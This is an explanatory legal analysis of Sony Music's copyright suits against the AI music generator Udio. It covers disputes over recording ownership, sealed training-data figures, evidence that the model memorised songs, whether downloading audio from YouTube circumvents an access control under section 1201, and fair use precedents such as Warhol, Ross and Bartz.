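Udio has fought hardest over who owns the recordings. In April 2025, Judge Hellerstein ordered the labels in the 2024 case to produce the deposit copies of their recordings and all their agreements with artists about ownership and works made for hire, as reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein orders record labels to produce deposit copies of registered works*. Deposit copies are the copies a label sends to the Copyright Office when it registers a work.

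A deposit copy shows which recording the label registered. An expert can compare it with the recording in Audible Magic's database and the file in Udio's collection. Without the deposit copy, Sony might match a file to one version of a track, such as a remaster, and then rely on a registration for another.

The agreements show how the label got its rights. If the owner registered a recording within five years of publication, a court presumes that the facts on the registration certificate are true, and Udio has to produce evidence to dispute them. Recordings from before 15 February 1972 have no such federal certificates, so contracts and other records matter more for them.

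Whether a recording was a work made for hire affects how long the label can keep the rights to it. Artists who transferred their rights in 1978 or later can generally reclaim them after 35 years, but not if the recording was made for hire. The question therefore matters most for music from the late 1970s and the 1980s. If a recording wasn't made for hire, Sony's claim doesn't automatically fail, since Sony may still own the recording through a transfer that the artist hasn't reversed. An exclusive licence can also be enough to support a claim, and Sony says it holds "Billie Jean" under one.

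Sony says it has a certificate for every recording in the 2026 case that was made since February 1972. The April 2025 order applied to a few hundred works. If a court demands the same documents for all 30,117 recordings, reviewing the contracts could take far longer than reviewing the audio.

### The secret size of the training data

Sony's May 2026 court papers included the total number of audio files it says Udio used, but the number is blank in the public versions.

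Udio asked Judge Hellerstein to keep its "confidential" data sealed. He agreed at first, but cancelled his order on 3 June and let both sides argue properly over whether the data should stay sealed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio's 'confidential' data* (2026).

Udio relied on the competitive harm Sanchez described, and stressed that it wasn't trying to hide which recordings Sony had found. It said the total was irrelevant to whether Sony should be allowed to add works to the case, and that it didn't accept Sony's figure as accurate.

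Sony Music replied that the public has a strong right to see complaints, and that one total reveals nothing about how Udio built its models. It argued that the decisions Udio cited protected source code and detailed descriptions of training. Sony also considers the total relevant to fair use because it shows the extent of the copying.

Sony had the better argument about competitive harm. Udio never explained what a rival would do after learning the total, other than compare it with its own total. But Hellerstein's refusal to accept the expanded complaint helped Udio, because courts give the public a weaker right to see documents that play little part in a decision.

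The number was probably still secret in early December 2026. Sony's July complaint uses only evidence from the 2024 case that was already on the public docket, and gives no exact total. Later press coverage doesn't give the figure or mention a final ruling on sealing.

If outsiders knew the total number of files in Udio's collection, they could work out what share came from Sony. For example, if Sony matched 300,000 files, those would be 10% of a collection of 3 million but only 1% of one of 30 million.

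### Has the model memorised the recordings?

Sony also claims that Udio's finished models show "overfitting", meaning that they have adapted too closely to their training data and perform poorly on anything new. An overfitted model asked for a jazz song about New York might return something very close to a jazz track it trained on. Udio denied this allegation in April 2026.

Apart from overfitting, the July complaint also alleges that the models have "indelibly memorized" Sony's recordings. Memorisation is narrower than overfitting and means that a model can reproduce particular items from its training data. A model can memorise a few songs that appear hundreds of times in that data while generalising normally from the rest. The prompt tests are evidence of memorisation for some hits, but not for all 30,117 recordings.

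A model is unlikely to hold every recording it trained on in full, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it has 5 billion parameters and stores each in two bytes, for a total of 10 gigabytes. If it trained on a million recordings, that leaves 10 kilobytes for each, enough for about 0.6 seconds of ordinary MP3 audio. Udio hasn't published the real numbers. A model can also use far more of its capacity on some songs than on others, so it could still have memorised individual hits.

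In *MusicLM* (2023), Agostinelli and colleagues at Google tested their music model for memorisation. They gave it up to ten seconds of a training recording and compared the next five seconds it generated with the real continuation, both in the coded form that the model works with. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, and about 1% matched approximately. A 1% rate would mean about 300 of the recordings on Sony's list, but the rate for Udio's models could be much higher or lower.

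Including lyrics in a prompt can make a model reproduce much more of its training music. In *Bob's Confetti* (2025), Roh and colleagues replaced the words of well-known songs with similar-sounding nonsense, so that "mom's spaghetti" became "Bob's confetti". Suno and an open model called YuE still produced music strikingly close to the originals in melody and rhythm. The labels supplied real lyrics when they tested Udio, which may explain much of their success. Their results are still evidence of what Udio trained on, because a model has to learn the link between words and tune from its training data. But they probably overstate how often Udio would reproduce a song when a user types only a general description.

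### What Udio's logs could add

Udio's prompt logs would give a better idea of how often this happens in ordinary use, and Udio must give Sony a sample of them by 18 December 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the two companies hired a neutral statistician to help them choose a representative sample. The court papers don't state the sample's size.

Sample size matters because close copies may be rare. If 1 track in 100,000 closely resembled a Sony recording, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Yet Udio was reportedly making 864,000 files a day soon after its launch, so it would have produced eight or nine close copies daily. A sample without any would show that close copies are uncommon, but not that Udio never makes them.

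The logs should also show what users ask for. Sanchez, Udio's chief executive, said in May 2026 that more than 90% of users "ask to make a song in the style of a favorite artist" or song. If so, prompts that point to a particular musician are normal, although most users presumably don't paste in the original lyrics as the labels did.

### An independent artist's test

On 4 December 2026 Zachary T. Bishop, an electronic musician from Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued Udio in federal court there. Boles (2026), in *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping*, describes a much simpler test than the labels'. In August 2025 Bishop typed "Song in the style of Zanther", with no lyrics, genre or tempo, and Udio returned a track called "Electric Reverie". Bishop says about 30 seconds of it substantially reproduce the chorus of his 2024 song "Tidal Wave".

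Bishop tried three more prompts in June 2026, each naming a different Zanther song. One of the resulting tracks allegedly has a lead synthesiser line much like the original's. Bishop accuses Udio of copying all four songs, which are on YouTube. Udio had not publicly responded when the suit was first reported.

If the 30 seconds are as close as Bishop says, they are stronger evidence for that one song than most of the labels' examples. Bishop gave the model no words to work from, and a little-known artist's song is unlikely to have many cover versions that the model could have learned the chorus from. A court will want to know how many other prompts Bishop tried, and whether the chorus is distinctive or just typical synth-pop.

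Unlike Sony, Bishop may also be able to sue over a generated track that only imitates the melody, because independent musicians often own the song as well as the recording.

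## Did Udio break the law by downloading music from YouTube?

No court has decided this yet. Udio admits taking audio from YouTube to train its models. Sony says Udio had to break a digital lock to get it, which would be illegal even if training on the music is fair use. Udio replies that the lock only stops people from copying videos that anyone can watch for free, and that the law doesn't forbid bypassing that kind of lock. In April 2026 Judge Hellerstein let Sony's claim go ahead without deciding whether the lock only prevents copying.

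### What Udio admits

Udio admitted using the program YT-DLP to get some of its training data, but it didn't say how much, and it didn't admit bypassing any protection. It treated Sony's allegation that it had done so as a legal conclusion that needed no response, and said it didn't know enough about YouTube's design to confirm Sony's description.

The labels added the YouTube claim in October 2025, more than a year after they first sued. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's bid to dismiss claims of 'illegal scraping' from YouTube* links the timing to a case against Anthropic, in which a judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but downloading them from pirate libraries was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Udio's lawyers called the new claim "a gambit" to get around fair use. They may be right about the motive, but the labels had also learned new facts that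 year. In May 2025, for example, Suno told them it had downloaded audio from YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

### The rolling cipher

Every music video at issue has two web addresses, according to UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion* (2025), which the three major record labels filed together. Viewers can see the address of the page, which opens YouTube's player, but not the address of the media file that the player plays. YouTube encrypts the file's address using a method that it changes periodically, known as the "rolling cipher".

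The labels say an outside program must decipher the file's address before it can fetch the file. They allege that YT-DLP does this automatically and then saves the audio as a permanent file.

The cipher protects an arrangement in which the labels let YouTube stream their videos free to viewers and receive a share of the advertising revenue. YouTube Premium subscribers can save videos for offline viewing, but only as temporary copies inside YouTube's app.

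### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, distinguishes two kinds of technical protection. An access control is a measure that ordinarily requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can gain access to a work. A copy control protects one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce the work. The Act treats them differently:

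| | Bypassing it | Dealing in tools for bypassing it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, such as a password on a paid website | Illegal | Illegal |
| Copy control, such as a system that stops people from copying a digital tape | Legal under section 1201 | Illegal |

Sony accuses Udio of using YT-DLP, not of making or distributing it, so its circumvention claim can succeed only if the rolling cipher is an access control. If the cipher is just a copy control, Sony still has its ordinary infringement claims, but Udio can defend against those by arguing fair use.

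Congress deliberately did not ban the bypassing of copy controls, and the two sides disagree about why. In its motion to dismiss the claim, Uncharted Labs (2025) started the history with a 1995 bill that would have banned only the trade in bypassing tools. Record companies and other media businesses wanted Congress to ban bypassing as well, for any kind of protection. Technology groups objected that this would block legal copying, and the 1998 Act was a compromise. The RIAA's Hilary Rosen endorsed the compromise in 1997, although she said most of the record industry would have liked it to go further. The Copyright Office explained in 1998 that Congress had left out the ban because copying can be fair use.

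The labels prefer the explanation in a Senate report, which is that Congress saw no need for a second ban because copying without permission was already illegal. Both explanations could be true, and neither settles which kind of control YouTube uses.

### The case for a copy control

Udio argues that an access control is a lock you have to open before you can watch or listen at all. YouTube's music videos have no such lock, because anyone can play them without a password. The labels say in their complaint that the cipher exists to prevent "downloading, copying, or distribution", which sounds like a copy control. Udio also quotes a House committee report, according to which the ban on bypassing access controls doesn't apply to what people do after gaining authorised access to a work, even if they then bypass other protections.

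Udio expected the labels to reply that YouTube plays the video but hides the file. Copyright protects the work, meaning the performance, rather than the file that stores it. Udio says that hiding the file does not control access to the work, because anyone can hear the performance.

Two earlier cases help Udio. In 2004 the printer maker Lexmark tried to use section 1201 against a company whose chips let other manufacturers' toner cartridges pass Lexmark's authentication check. Lexmark said the check controlled access to the printer's software. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. In *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), a California judge dismissed a claim over downloads from streaming websites, reasoning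 that the ban did not cover technology that permits access but restricts copying.

### The case for an access control

The labels point out that Congress wrote "controls access", not "prevents access". YouTube lets people watch videos, but with advertisements, inside its own player, and subject to age and country restrictions. The labels say the cipher enforces those conditions, and that a single measure can control both access and copying.

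They rely mainly on cases about DVDs. Film studios encrypted their discs and gave the keys only to manufacturers of licensed players. Anyone who bought a disc could watch the film on such a player but could not copy it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit rejected the argument that buyers' permission to watch a film also allowed them to decrypt the disc to watch it on another device.

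*Disney v. VidAngel* (2017) is even closer to Udio's situation. VidAngel bought discs, decrypted them with other software and copied the films to its servers. It argued that the studios let customers decrypt discs to watch them and objected only to copying, so the encryption could not be an access control. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that the encryption could be both an access control and a copy control. The labels say this ruling makes *Hattler* obsolete.

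Nobody can watch an encrypted DVD without a key, and the studios gave keys only to selected companies. But YouTube's player works for anyone with a browser, and the encryption the labels describe covers only the file's address, not the music itself.

Suno made a similar point in Massachusetts, where the labels wanted to add the same YouTube claim. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, was not convinced. By Suno's logic, he wrote, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. He thought the key fact in *VidAngel* was that the studios had authorised only one means of access and the company had used another. He also thought *Lexmark* did not apply, because nobody had pointed to a way of reaching the recordings on YouTube without its player. If the player itself has to go through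 the cipher, the public page does not provide unprotected access to the recordings.

Sony probably has the better argument in New York, where judges have to follow *Corley*. But *Corley* also describes copy controls as technology that permits access to a work while preventing copying. Udio can fairly say that this describes YouTube.

### What does YT-DLP actually do?

Even if the cipher is an access control, Sony has to prove that Udio circumvented it. The Act defines circumvention as decrypting a work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the access control, without the copyright owner's authority.

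Under a limit Saylor described, a person who goes through the authorised process without permission has not circumvented it, which could help the AI companies. In a New York case from 2004, *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, a company used someone else's password to get into a competitor's website. The judge held that the company had bypassed the need for permission but not the password system. If YT-DLP works out a file's address with information that YouTube gives every visitor, Udio can argue that this information is YouTube's own key. VidAngel also said it had been given the key, but it lost because the studios had given keys only to licensed players. Sony would need to show that YouTube likewise meant the key only for its own player.

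Saylor said he couldn't yet tell whether YT-DLP uses an issued key, bypasses the cipher altogether or does something in between. He also had to infer that YouTube's player deciphers the address, because the labels didn't explain in their complaint how the player finds the file.

The labels told Hellerstein that Udio did not dispute the circumvention. That was true only for the motion to dismiss, in which a defendant has to accept the plaintiff's allegations. Udio also reserved the argument that the cipher is too "porous" to be effective. That argument looks weak because, under the Act, effectiveness depends on how a measure works in ordinary use, not on how hard it is to defeat.

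Much of the evidence will probably have to come from YouTube, which is not a party to the case. Because YouTube keeps changing the cipher, experts will also need to establish how the cipher worked when Udio downloaded the music.

### The ruling of 15 April 2026

In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hellerstein (2026) decided only that Sony had alleged enough to continue. He found it plausible, on Sony's account, that YouTube uses technology to "regulate access to its content" and that Udio circumvented it. He wrote that whether YouTube's measures are access controls in the legal sense "requires a greater factual record than the pleadings contain". Udio may raise its arguments again once that record exists.

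Udio had told Hellerstein that DVD encryption works differently from YouTube's measures. He replied that the complaint did not describe YouTube's measures well enough to show whether the difference was decisive.

The labels' lawyers sent the ruling to Saylor the next day. Their covering letter, *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (Trehan, 2026), said that Hellerstein had "rejected" Udio's distinction between DVDs and the cipher. This overstated the ruling, although the same sentence added that Hellerstein could not properly analyse the distinction at that stage.

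### Other rulings since late 2025

Hellerstein faced the same question in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a proposed class action that independent recording artists brought against Udio on 16 June 2025. They accuse Udio of getting around protections on Spotify as well as YouTube. He let that claim proceed too, on 21 May 2026. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to deviate from my reasoning in Sony". The decision therefore adds little independent support for Sony. The Spotify part may be easier for the artists to win, because Spotify normally requires listeners to log in, and Udio itself calls a password the typical access control. But Udio's admissions in Sony's case cover only YouTube.

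In the same May ruling, Hellerstein dismissed the artists' claim that Udio had made derivative works from their music, but allowed them to revise it. He also dismissed a claim under Tennessee law because federal copyright law overrode it. The artists asked him to reconsider the Tennessee claim, saying they would have alleged that Udio extracted their voices and identities separately from the recordings. In *Order and Opinion Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration*, Hellerstein (2026) refused on 17 August because they had not alleged this before. He accepted that training on an artist's voice might in some circumstances affect rights other than copyright, and gave them 30 days to ask for permission to amend their complaint. The request to reconsider did not involve the YouTube claim.

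The day after that order, Saylor allowed the labels to add their YouTube claim against Suno. His decision is a stronger sign that other judges may accept Sony's theory, because he analysed the DVD and *Lexmark* cases himself. But he too was judging allegations rather than evidence.

In California, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi reached a similar result in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two online video creators that did not involve AI training. Slashdot, a technology news site, reports that she treated the rolling cipher as an access control even though anyone can watch the videos, and refused to dismiss the claim. The defence had suggested that screen recording, which does not require deciphering a hidden address, could explain the copied footage. Udio cannot use that explanation for the data it downloaded with YT-DLP.

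Another judge in Hellerstein's court reached the opposite conclusion, but about a much weaker barrier. The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and IGN, accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files, which ask automated programs not to copy parts of a website. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, comparing the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". He found neither an access control nor circumvention, because OpenAI's program could reach the articles without disabling anything.

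Ziff Davis had already asked to add allegations that reputable companies program their software to obey robots.txt. Three days after the first ruling, Stein's second *Opinion & Order* (2025) refused the amendment, because robots.txt still had no effect on a program whose maker chose to ignore it. If the labels have described the rolling cipher correctly, a program that ignores it does not get the music file, so Stein's reasoning gives Udio little help on that point.

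### Yout v. RIAA

The Second Circuit could settle the classification for New York courts in *Yout v. RIAA*. Yout runs a website that turns YouTube videos into audio files. Notices from the RIAA led Google to remove many of Yout's links from its search results, and Yout sued in 2020, asking a Connecticut court to declare its service legal (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). Underhill (2022), in *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, decided against Yout, reading "controls access" more broadly than "prevents access" so that it covered measures that keep users away from where YouTube stores downloadable files.

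Yout appealed. Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc* reports that the Second Circuit heard the case on 5 February 2024, when one judge spoke of its "big stakes". The appeal was pending when Hellerstein ruled in April 2026, and the court had still not decided it by early December, almost three years after the hearing.

Udio filed a brief in the appeal, which the labels say was about two years late. Udio argues that Yout's case is a poor guide to Udio's because Yout offers a tool to the public, and dealing in tools that bypass either kind of control is illegal, so Underhill did not need to decide which kind was involved. The labels respond that he also considered the ban on bypassing access controls, and that Yout made the same argument as Udio about free videos. Either way, the Second Circuit might rule against Yout without classifying the cipher.

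If the Second Circuit holds that the cipher is an access control, federal judges in New York will have to follow that ruling, but Udio could still dispute how YT-DLP works and whether Sony has the right to sue. If it holds that the cipher is only a copy control, Sony's YouTube claim will almost certainly fail in both the 2024 and 2026 cases, though its infringement claims will continue. Judge Saylor, in Massachusetts, would not have to follow either ruling. If no decision comes in time, Judge Vargas, who now has the 2024 case, may have to decide herself which kind of control the cipher is.

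The labels also cite *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov* (2021), in which a Virginia court found that a stream-ripping service had violated section 1201 by bypassing the cipher. That decision carries less weight because the service's operator had stopped defending the case.

### Did the bypassing injure Sony?

Udio denies that the labels are "injured" persons who may sue over the bypassing. It also says at least one of them lacks standing under the Constitution, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete harm of its own. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno raised the same two defences on 1 September 2026. Both companies use the law firm Latham & Watkins. Their answers do not explain the argument, and no ruling on it had emerged by early December.

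Udio will presumably argue that YouTube, not Sony, built and operated the technology meant to prevent downloading. It could add that any harm to Sony came from the copying, which Sony is already suing over separately.

Sony can reasonably reply that Congress evidently expected copyright owners to enforce the ban, because the Act defines both access controls and circumvention in terms of the copyright owner's authority. Sony also gets a share of YouTube's advertising revenue, and a program that downloads the file directly shows no advertisements. The loss from one download is tiny, but even a small financial loss can be a concrete injury.

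The defence may work better against claims over individual recordings. Sony has to show which of its recordings Udio took from YouTube by bypassing the cipher, and a label with no such recordings would have suffered no injury. The labels say they upload their music to artists' official channels, but Udio may have taken a fan's upload of the same recording. Sony would then also have to explain how the cipher on that copy operated with Sony's authority.

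### Is it legal to download a public video?

A video's being public supports Udio's argument about access controls, but does not by itself make downloading it legal. A download is a copy, and Uncharted Labs acknowledged in its brief that downloading "unquestionably implicates" the owner's right of reproduction. Anyone who downloads a protected recording therefore needs permission or a defence such as fair use.

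In its April 2026 answer, Udio also claims that it had an express or implied licence, but does not say who granted it. This is hard to believe because YouTube's terms of service forbid downloading unless the service expressly allows it or YouTube and, where necessary, the rights holder have agreed in writing. Udio is right, though, that these terms are not a technological measure. Breaking them might make Udio liable to YouTube for breach of contract, but would not violate section 1201.

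### Why fair use may not excuse the bypassing

Udio's brief describes fair use as "presumptively not a defense" to bypassing access controls. The Act preserves fair use as a defence to copyright infringement, but bypassing an access control is a separate violation, which a person can commit without infringing any copyright. In *VidAngel*, the court considered whether fair use excused the copying and dealt with the decryption separately. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit wrote that fair use had never guaranteed people access to a work so that they could copy it by their "preferred technique".

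A judge could therefore find that Udio's training was fair use and still hold it liable for bypassing the cipher, with separate damages for each act. The source of the recordings may also count against Udio when a court weighs fair use.

Congress allows the Librarian of Congress to exempt particular types of work from the ban every three years if the ban is getting in the way of legal uses. The labels cite exemptions for captioning films, repairing devices, reading data from a patient's own medical implant and preserving old software in libraries. None of these would cover a company training a commercial music generator.

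Udio's objection to the labels' reading is still serious. Much music and video now reaches the public by streaming. If technology that stops users from downloading a stream always counts as an access control, copyright owners can make many fair uses illegal simply by adding it. Congress left copy controls out of the ban on circumvention partly to avoid that.

The labels reply that Udio could have bought the recordings, in which case the dispute over its copying would have been only about fair use. This is a good answer for commercial music, which labels usually sell as downloads or CDs, but a weaker one for the many videos available only on YouTube.

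## Is copying recordings to train a music generator fair use?

Copying recordings to train a music generator may be fair use, but Udio has a harder case than the companies that trained chatbots on books. This is because Udio's models only make music, which is also what Sony sells, whereas a chatbot can write code or translate a letter as well as imitate a novel. In June 2025, two judges in California found that training chatbots on books was fair use. No ruling on a music generator had emerged by early December 2026. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) found that the wider question of whether AI training is fair use was still unsettled in US courts on 5 November.

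The first three factors concern why Udio copied, what it copied and how much. The fourth is harm to the market, which may count for more than any of the others. It overlaps with the first factor, because a product with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it.

### What was the copying for?

In its 2024 answer, Udio called its copying a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public". It said the copies served only to reveal patterns in musical styles, and that the resulting tracks are lawful because a recording copyright doesn't cover imitations. Udio argues that copying is also lawful if its only purpose is to make a lawful product.

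Udio also described how people use the tool. One user made a song to propose to his fiancée, and a former musician who had lost the use of his hands could make music again. These examples help Udio's case because no record in Sony's catalogue would have met either person's need.

Sony Music answers that Udio's only reason for training a model on recordings was to generate competing recordings. It says co-founder David Ding praised users who were marketing their Udio tracks on services like Spotify. Udio also charges subscription fees, which makes its commercial purpose hard to deny.

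Sony adds that fair use exists to help people create, and that machine-made imitations are not human expression. This argument is weaker, because Google's searchable index of books was not human expression either, and the Second Circuit still held that Google's copying of the books was fair use.

Sony relies most on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 so that Andy Warhol could use the photograph once as the basis for an illustration. Warhol made a series of portraits from it. After Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed another of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning, but the Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because her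 photograph and the portrait served the same purpose, illustrating a magazine story about Prince.

Under *Warhol*, the first factor will probably weigh against a commercial use that has "the same or highly similar purposes" as the original, unless the copier has some other justification. The dispute is then about whether to describe Udio's purpose as analysing patterns in music, which is different from entertaining people, or as generating tracks for people to enjoy, which is the same purpose as the original recordings have.

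Both sides can draw on *Warhol*. The Court ruled only on the use that Goldsmith complained about, the magazine licence, and left open whether Warhol's other uses of the image were fair. Udio can argue that Sony complains only about copies made for analysis. Sony can respond that the Court cared about what the copier was ultimately selling, and that Udio analysed the recordings only to sell new ones.

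Sony probably has the stronger argument in New York. Both California judges found training a chatbot highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books, but they were considering general-purpose products. Udio's best reply is to show from its logs that many people use it to make private songs and jokes they would never have looked for in a record label's catalogue.

### Copies that the public never sees

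Udio wrote in August 2024 that every court asked about hidden copying for a non-infringing product had allowed it. It cited five cases:

- **Google Books.** In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit let Google scan millions of library books to build a search index that showed users only short snippets.
- **Image search.** In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the Ninth Circuit let a search engine copy photographs and show them as thumbnails.
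- **Plagiarism detection.** In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit let a company store students' essays so that it could check other essays against them.
- **Video games.** In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let a games company copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console.
- **Phone software.** In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court let Google reuse part of the Java programming interface in its Android system.

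The first three cases are only partly helpful. A search engine helps people find a book or a picture, and a plagiarism checker compares essays. Nobody would use these products as a substitute for the original works. Udio's service doesn't help listeners find Sony's recordings or give them information about those recordings.

*Sega* is closer because Accolade's games competed with Sega's. But Accolade copied the code to reach functional details that copyright did not protect, and it had no other practical way to do so. Udio can argue that copyright does not protect musical styles either. Sony says Udio wanted the expressive qualities of the recordings, such as how a performance stirs emotion. In music it is hard to distinguish a style from the expression in a particular performance.

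Udio overstates its case when it describes Android as a "directly competing product". The Supreme Court found the use fair partly because it thought Android was not a market substitute for Java's existing desktop software.

Udio's 2024 claim of an unbroken record is out of date, whether or not it was right at the time. In 2025 a judge ruled against a company whose AI product never showed users the material it had copied, and an appeals court has since upheld the decision.

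### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that prints short summaries, called headnotes, above court opinions. A start-up called Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from the opinions. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. Ross's users saw only text from the opinions, which are in the public domain.

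In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that the use was not fair. On the first factor, he found no "further purpose or different character" because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool (quoted in Jenner & Block, *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Ross won the second factor because the headnotes were not very creative and the third because it had not shown them to the public, but it lost the fourth.

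The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) wrote in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the decision barely engaged with the relevant case law and was wrong to put the fourth factor above the others. But he conceded that the finding on market harm might be reasonable, since Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. At the hearing in June 2026, the judges seemed doubtful about *Sega*, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*. Judge Bove pointed out that *Sega* was about reverse engineering computer code, whereas Ross already had the court opinions and chose to copy the headnotes anyway.

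The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. In *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, Law360 called it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Thomson Reuters' headnotes for a "highly similar purpose" and hoped to compete directly with the company.

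The court also noted that Ross's AI was not generative, because it only returned existing text. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, still thinks the reasoning should worry generative AI companies (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance, an authors' group that favours broad fair use, called the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

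Before the appeal, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed three ways in which Ross differed from the big AI cases: its system was not generative, the legal summaries it copied involved little creativity, and it competed more directly with the owner of the material.

Udio's output is new, so it has a stronger argument than Ross did that its copying served a different purpose. But Sony's recordings are far more creative than headnotes, which weakens Udio's fair use defense. Udio's tracks can also appear beside Sony's on the same streaming services, so Udio resembles Ross more than a chatbot company does.

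Udio can also argue that, unlike Ross, it had no alternative to using protected works. Ross could have written its questions from the court opinions. A developer who used only recordings whose US protection has expired would have nothing made after 1925, and a model trained on them could hardly produce modern pop. This shows that Udio needed modern recordings, but not that it needed to use them without a licence. Udio has since signed licences covering a large part of the industry.

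### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor favours Sony, because commercial music is the kind of creative work that copyright most strongly protects. Udio can say little in reply, except that the recordings were already published, since unpublished works get extra protection, and that a recording copyright is narrower than most others because it allows imitation. But judges seldom decide a case on this factor, and Ross lost its case even though the factor favoured it.

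On the third factor, Sony says Udio copied every recording in full and quotes the Second Circuit's remark in *Authors Guild v. Google* that fair use is more likely "when small amounts" are copied. Google won that case even though it had copied every book in full. The court asked whether Google needed the whole book for its purpose and how much of it the public could see. Google needed full copies because a search index that covered half of each book would have missed half the results. It showed the public snippets of about an eighth of a page and permanently blocked some passages so that nobody could piece a book together.

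Udio can make a similar argument on both points. Its model had to learn the structure of whole songs, including where a chorus returns, so short extracts would have taught it less. And Sony does not claim that any generated track contains part of one of its recordings.

The Second Circuit limited fair use in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts around the clock so that its clients could search them by keyword and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the search function was useful but held that the clips made too much of the broadcasts available. If Udio's logs show that ordinary users often get close copies of Sony's music, Sony will argue that Udio, like TVEyes, does more than analyze recordings internally. The comparison would be imperfect because TVEyes showed the original footage, while Udio generates new audio.

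The purpose of copying can outweigh the amount copied, either for or against fair use. Five months before its *Ross* ruling, the Third Circuit held that a website's word-for-word republication of building standards was probably fair use, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains. Local building codes had incorporated those standards, and the website republished them to tell people what the law said. Ross lost even though it showed the public none of the headnotes.

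Sony's argument about the total number of files in Udio's collection fits the third fair use factor poorly. The statute compares the portion used with "the copyrighted work as a whole", so the measure is how much of each recording Udio copied. The number of files is more relevant to market harm.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the ruling most likely to shape the parties' arguments about Udio's stored files. Three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both sets of files in a central library and used selections from them for training.

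In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco considered these uses separately. He held that training was fair use because the authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books, and because he thought learning from text to write new text was a very different purpose from selling the text. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But he refused to excuse the pirated library (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025).

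EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that Alsup analysed the training separately from the storage. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, so he saw the library as having a purpose separate from training. Each pirated copy also replaced one that Anthropic could have bought. He doubted that any company could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have obtained the book lawfully, even if it later put the copy to a fair use.

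Anthropic settled with the authors before any trial or appeal, so no higher court reviewed the distinction. Other judges may reject it. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same California court ruled for Meta and judged its downloads in light of their purpose, which was training, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

### Did Udio build a library of its own?

Sony Music's second complaint seems written with *Bartz* in mind. Sony calls the stored recordings a "permanent database or central library", which Udio allegedly uses to test and improve its models and develop new products, as well as to train later models. Sony argues that copying for this library was not transformative, so Udio needs to justify it even if the training was fair use.

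Sony still has to prove much of this. It makes the allegation about a permanent library "upon information and belief", which means it suspects this but has no direct knowledge. The most useful evidence would be internal messages or access records that show what Udio intended when it downloaded the files and whether its engineers have used them since.

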